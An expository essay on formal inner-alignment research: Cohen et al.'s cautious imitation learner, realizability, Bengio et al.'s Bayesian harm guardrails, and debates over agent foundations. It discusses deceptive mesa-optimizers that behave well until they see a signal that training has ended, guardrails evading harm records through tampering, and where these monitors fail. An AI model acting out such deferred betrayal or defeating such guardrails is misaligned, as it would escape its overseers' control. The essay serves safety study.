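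The third person claimed that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex than a harmless predictor, because it needs a model of the world and a goal as well. If $\ell$ is the length of the shortest suitable program, the claim is

$$\ell(\text{predicts well}) \;<\; \ell(\text{predicts well and pursues its own goal}).$$

If someone could prove a large enough difference, designers could choose the shortest program that fits the data. But Demski says nobody knows how to prove it. Text written by people is full of goals and plans, so a program that predicts it well may already contain descriptions of both, and pursuing a goal may take only a few more instructions. Penalising slow programs doesn't clearly help either, because a program could spread the calculations it needs for a betrayal over months of ordinary work.

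Demski wanted researchers to choose definitions such that proving a system met one would rule out the danger. One candidate is accuracy on new cases, but *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that a system that makes only one mistake in a million decisions could still make it at a crucial moment. Researchers could give important decisions more weight, but they would then have to say which decisions are important.

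His evidence is a few conversations, so it doesn't show how common the misconceptions were. He also thinks forming good concepts still requires informal work, and he admitted he was offering a loose set of possible formal problems rather than one.

### A learner that acts only when its models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) worked out one such problem completely in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. It uses only a *top set* of these models. A model belongs to this set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of all models at least as probable as itself.

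The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the demonstrator turning left and 30 per cent to turning right, while another assigns 50 per cent to each. The learner turns left 50 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent of the time. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

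Now suppose the top set has 100 models. One is the true model, and the other 99 have matched the demonstrator so far but predict that the demonstrator will empty the company's bank account on 1 March. If the learner followed the majority, it would empty the account that day. It asks instead, because the true model gives that action a probability of zero. The 99 bad models can make the learner ask unnecessary questions, but they can't make it do anything the true model rules out. If the true model were missing, the remaining models would all agree, and the learner would empty the account without asking.

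Cohen and colleagues therefore state realizability as their first assumption: the demonstrator's policy is in the class, and so has a prior probability $w$ above zero. They prove that

$$P(\text{the true model is always in the top set}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

If $w$ is 1/1,000 and the designer sets $\alpha$ to 1/100,000, this probability is at least 99 per cent. They also limit how often the learner asks for help. If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, and there are $|A|$ actions, then

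$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t q_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

Such a sum can stay finite only if $q_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the learner asks questions less and less often, though it may never stop.

The main safety result covers a fixed number of steps and assumes that the true model stays in the top set. Under those conditions, any event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator always acted is also unlikely when the learner acts. But the limit on the event's probability under the learner shrinks much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator. The theorem also requires the world to react to an action in the same way whoever chose it, a condition that someone who only proposed "ask when the models disagree" might not have thought to mention. A thief who waits until the human has gone home violates this condition.

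In a simulation, the demonstrator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the learner considered about half a million models of her preferences. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner averaged about 487 requests for help per run, and no client left. About 12,300 steps per run involved a client request, so the learner asked for help in roughly 4 per cent of those steps. The theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubed probabilities exceeds $10^{44}$ in this example, so the proof alone doesn't indicate how well the learner would perform. The simulation also included the true demonstrator in the model class by design.

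Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are that the model class must include the truth and that $\alpha$ must be chosen well. They say that any computational model of a real demonstrator will differ from that person, and they leave approximate realizability to later work. They find it plausible that if the best model in the class rarely caused a particular disaster, the learner would rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this.

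### An argument about deception turns out to be about realizability

Cohen presented the result online as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He noted that the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator, which avoids the usual problems of an agent that has to model a world containing itself. Cohen stated his premises in the post, so commenters could argue about specific ones.

One commenter asked how many questions the learner would need, and described a hard case with $N$ models and $N$ decisions. At each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. At one decision, that model is the true one and following the majority would be a catastrophe. At every other decision, it is a bad model. The learner can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask every time. If the true model has a prior of one in a million, the learner may need a million questions, and the commenter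 thought the real prior could be incomparably smaller. Cohen replied that this case was far-fetched, because real observations would quickly rule out a large share of the models.

Another commenter sketched a better rule for models that make definite predictions about two possible actions. If the true model has a prior of at least $\delta$, and all the malign models together have at most $\epsilon$, the rule needs on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ questions. With $\delta$ at one in a million and $\epsilon$ at 1 per cent, it needs roughly 10,000 questions instead of a million. The discussion could then turn to the ratio $\epsilon/\delta$, which one participant thought might be $2^{100}$ or more. That would make the method hopeless.

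A separate exchange began when one participant doubted that Cohen's result would carry over to *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks, because training adjusts one program little by little and may find a deceptive program even if a correct one exists. The other participant proposed training a network on a huge variety of artificial worlds and rewarding it for making predictions only when it could be confident. The sceptic answered that a deceptive program could behave well until it saw a sign that training was over, such as the factors of a particular enormous number that nobody has yet factored.

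The proposer asked how the program would recognise the real world, since by the realizability assumption the real world comes from the same distribution as the artificial ones. The sceptic didn't see the relevance, having understood realizability to mean only that the true model had a prior above zero, which is no help if a deceptive model has a higher one. The proposer explained that the size of the prior matters too, because the guarantees weaken as it shrinks. The sceptic then agreed that, on this definition, the difficulty lay in the realizability assumption, but seriously doubted that the assumption would apply in practice.

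A short calculation shows why their two definitions led to different conclusions. Let $\bar f$ be a program's average failure rate over worlds drawn from the prior, and $f$ its failure rate in the real world, which has prior $w$. The average includes the real world's contribution, $w f$, and no other contribution is negative. Therefore

$$f \;\le\; \frac{\bar f}{w}.$$

If the program fails in one artificial world in a million and $w$ is 1/1,000, it fails in the real world with probability at most 1/1,000. If $w$ is one in a billion, the limit is 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Both values of $w$ are above zero, so both satisfy the sceptic's definition, but only the first gives a useful guarantee.

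This exchange supports the case for formal statements because the theorem gave the two participants a specific premise to argue about, which the general question of whether networks become deceptive had not. However, they still used the word "realizability" differently, even though the paper had labelled the assumption from the start. They found the difference when one of them explained in ordinary words what the assumption implied.

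### Limiting harm with a cautious predictor

Cohen's learner uses caution to decide when to ask. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to decide which of another system's actions to block. The paper's *guardrail* estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high.

Suppose a committee has ten equally plausible members, and one unknown member has the correct theory. Nine put the risk of an action at 0.1 per cent, and the tenth puts it at 50 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, so a guardrail that rejects risks above 10 per cent would allow the action, even though the real risk is 50 per cent if the tenth member is right. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate would reject every action whose real risk is above 10 per cent, provided that the correct member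 is on the committee.

In practice the committee is a top set of theories, chosen by the same rule as before. If $w$ is the prior of the true theory and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{top set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

The proof depends on one divided by the true theory's current probability. If the data come from the true theory, this number starts at $1/w$ and doesn't grow on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a price has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, because otherwise investors could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. The true theory's probability therefore has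 at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling below $w/100$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $w/100$, the theory has at least a 99 per cent chance of always staying in the top set.

This reasoning fails if the true theory is not among the hypotheses. In the earlier town example, hypothesis A put the yearly chance of a flood at 0.1 per cent, while B had the correct 1 per cent but predicted ordinary years badly. A guardrail that initially gives both equal weight will use B's figure, because it is higher. But the records favour A, and if $\alpha$ is 1/100,000, B typically drops out of the top set after about 150 years. The guardrail then puts the risk at a tenth of its true value. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and observations are independent, belief settles on the theories nearest to it, as in Berk's theorem, but these can still be wrong about harm.

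Formalisation also exposed a difficulty with measuring harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so data cannot favour the first. With a small enough $\alpha$, the top set will probably contain both until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can reject an attempt to tamper before it happens.

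Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The true reward rule came from the guardrail's own prior, so the experiment did not test what happens when realizability fails.

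These guardrails are closely related to a larger proposal, *Scientist AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building systems that help with research but don't act as agents, for example by training them on an objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the world. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), all at the non-profit LawZero, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world, and want to increase the first while limiting the other two. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety argument for the design.

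That argument appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which includes a simple result about what happens as training continues. Let $h_t$ be the harm over a whole course of events with a guardrail built from the predictor after $t$ training steps, and $h^*$ the harm with one built from the exact Bayesian posterior. If $L$ is the acceptable limit, then

$$h_t \to h^* \le L \qquad \text{as } t \text{ grows}.$$

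With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the harm approaches $h^*$. The inequality is the assumption that a guardrail built from the exact posterior would be safe enough. The main theorem adds a condition to cover every step of training as well as the limit.

In the limit result, the assumed inequality could fail if the true theory is missing from the hypotheses. A predictor could match the town's posterior perfectly and still be almost certain of hypothesis A. Realizability would be one reason to expect the inequality to hold, but the true theory would also need enough weight to affect the guardrail's decisions. The inequality could also hold without realizability, if the false theories were wrong only about harmless things. The inequality is therefore more relevant to safety than realizability is, but someone has to establish directly that the posterior guardrail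 is safe.

Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing realizability by using theories that explain only part of the world, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong, but they list this as an open problem. The 2026 work on robust bandits allows partial hypotheses, but it still assumes that one of them is true. It guarantees a good average reward over many rounds, whereas a guardrail has to work the first time an action could cause a disaster.

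### A faithful definition or an informative one

None of these theorems guarantees that its definitions match what people care about. Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck describe a *paradox of adequate formalisation*, which arises from a tension between two of Carnap's criteria, similarity and fruitfulness. We seem to learn nothing new from a formal concept that is completely faithful to the informal one, but if we do learn something new, the formal concept may no longer capture what the informal one meant.

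For example, suppose we want a machine to ask for help when it is unsure. Defining "unsure" as "lacking confidence" is faithful to the ordinary meaning but doesn't help anyone build the machine. Cohen and colleagues define it as disagreement among the models in the top set, and they can prove theorems about that. But when the true model is missing and all the others agree on emptying the bank account, the learner is "sure" by this definition, though most people would say it ought to have been unsure. The formal concept departs from the ordinary one exactly when realizability fails.

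Taken literally, the first half of the paradox is too strong, because a faithful definition can have unexpected consequences. Almost everyone accepts the mathematical definition of a computable predictor, yet it took a proof to show that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Departures from the informal concept can be useful too. Dutilh Novaes and Reck discuss simple statistical formulas that predict outcomes in many fields. Such a formula may combine only a few measurements and look little like an expert's judgement, but we can check its predictions against the results. Dutilh Novaes and Reck conclude that formalisation is inherently paradoxical but still worth doing.

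### Can experiments test a theory of agency?

Anyone can check a statistical formula against outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible for *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of agents that includes much of the work on embedded agency. In 2025 Alex Altair, who works in the field, wrote that he found it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his research. He argued that nobody can experiment on very powerful agents that don't exist yet, and that researchers already have enough information but don't understand it. He compared the field to the theory of computation, where people need some experience of the world to come up with the idea of a computing machine but can then work out much of the theory without further experiments.

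A critic replied that experiments are needed to find out whether a mathematical model describes anything real. Researchers can test theories cheaply on current AI models, which are already somewhat agentic. If a theory doesn't apply to these models or to people, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful machines. The critic also thought computation might be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people remember the few elegant ideas that turned out to be useful and forget the rest.

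Another participant pointed out that science has gained many basic concepts from thought experiments and mathematics, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines. Most experiments are forgotten too, so a low success rate isn't a problem only for theory. The critic answered that such ideas became reliable because scientists later compared them with observations and discarded the ones that failed.

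The dispute continued in 2026. One side argued that nobody knows whether experiments on present systems are relevant to superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet and a future AI might invent entirely new designs. The other side expected today's designs to influence later ones. A participant who had surveyed the field asked why theories meant to apply to any agent had hardly been used on language models. For instance, researchers could look inside a model for signs of logical induction instead of just asking it what it would do in Newcomb's problem.

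Part of the disagreement is about what kind of theory to expect. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which has general principles but also many mechanisms. It argues that flaws in expected-utility theory don't imply that a better general theory exists for agents with limited computing power. A commenter replied that a theory of limited agents should reduce to the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear, much as newer theories in physics agree with older ones where the older ones worked. This is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't show that such a theory exists.

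They also disagreed about whether AI safety is an engineering problem, like landing on the Moon, or still needs basic science. The commenter thought the field had only reached the stage of the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. If so, the lack of tests on finished machines isn't surprising. But the equation was useful because it made predictions about rockets that people could build.

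No experiment could refute the theorem about Cohen's learner, because the theorem follows from its assumptions, but an experiment can test whether a particular system satisfies them. Demski describes a rough version of the learner in which a neural network is trained many times from different starting points, and the system acts only if the resulting networks agree. This helps if at least one network is right when the others are wrong. If five networks are each wrong in 1 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, all five are wrong together about once in ten billion cases, but the extra networks add no protection if all five always make the same errors.

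In the debate about deception, the sceptic cited evidence that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. Researchers can measure how often such networks make the same mistake on tasks with known answers. A high rate would be a good reason not to rely on their agreement, while a low rate would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the networks fail independently on tasks where nobody knows the right answer.
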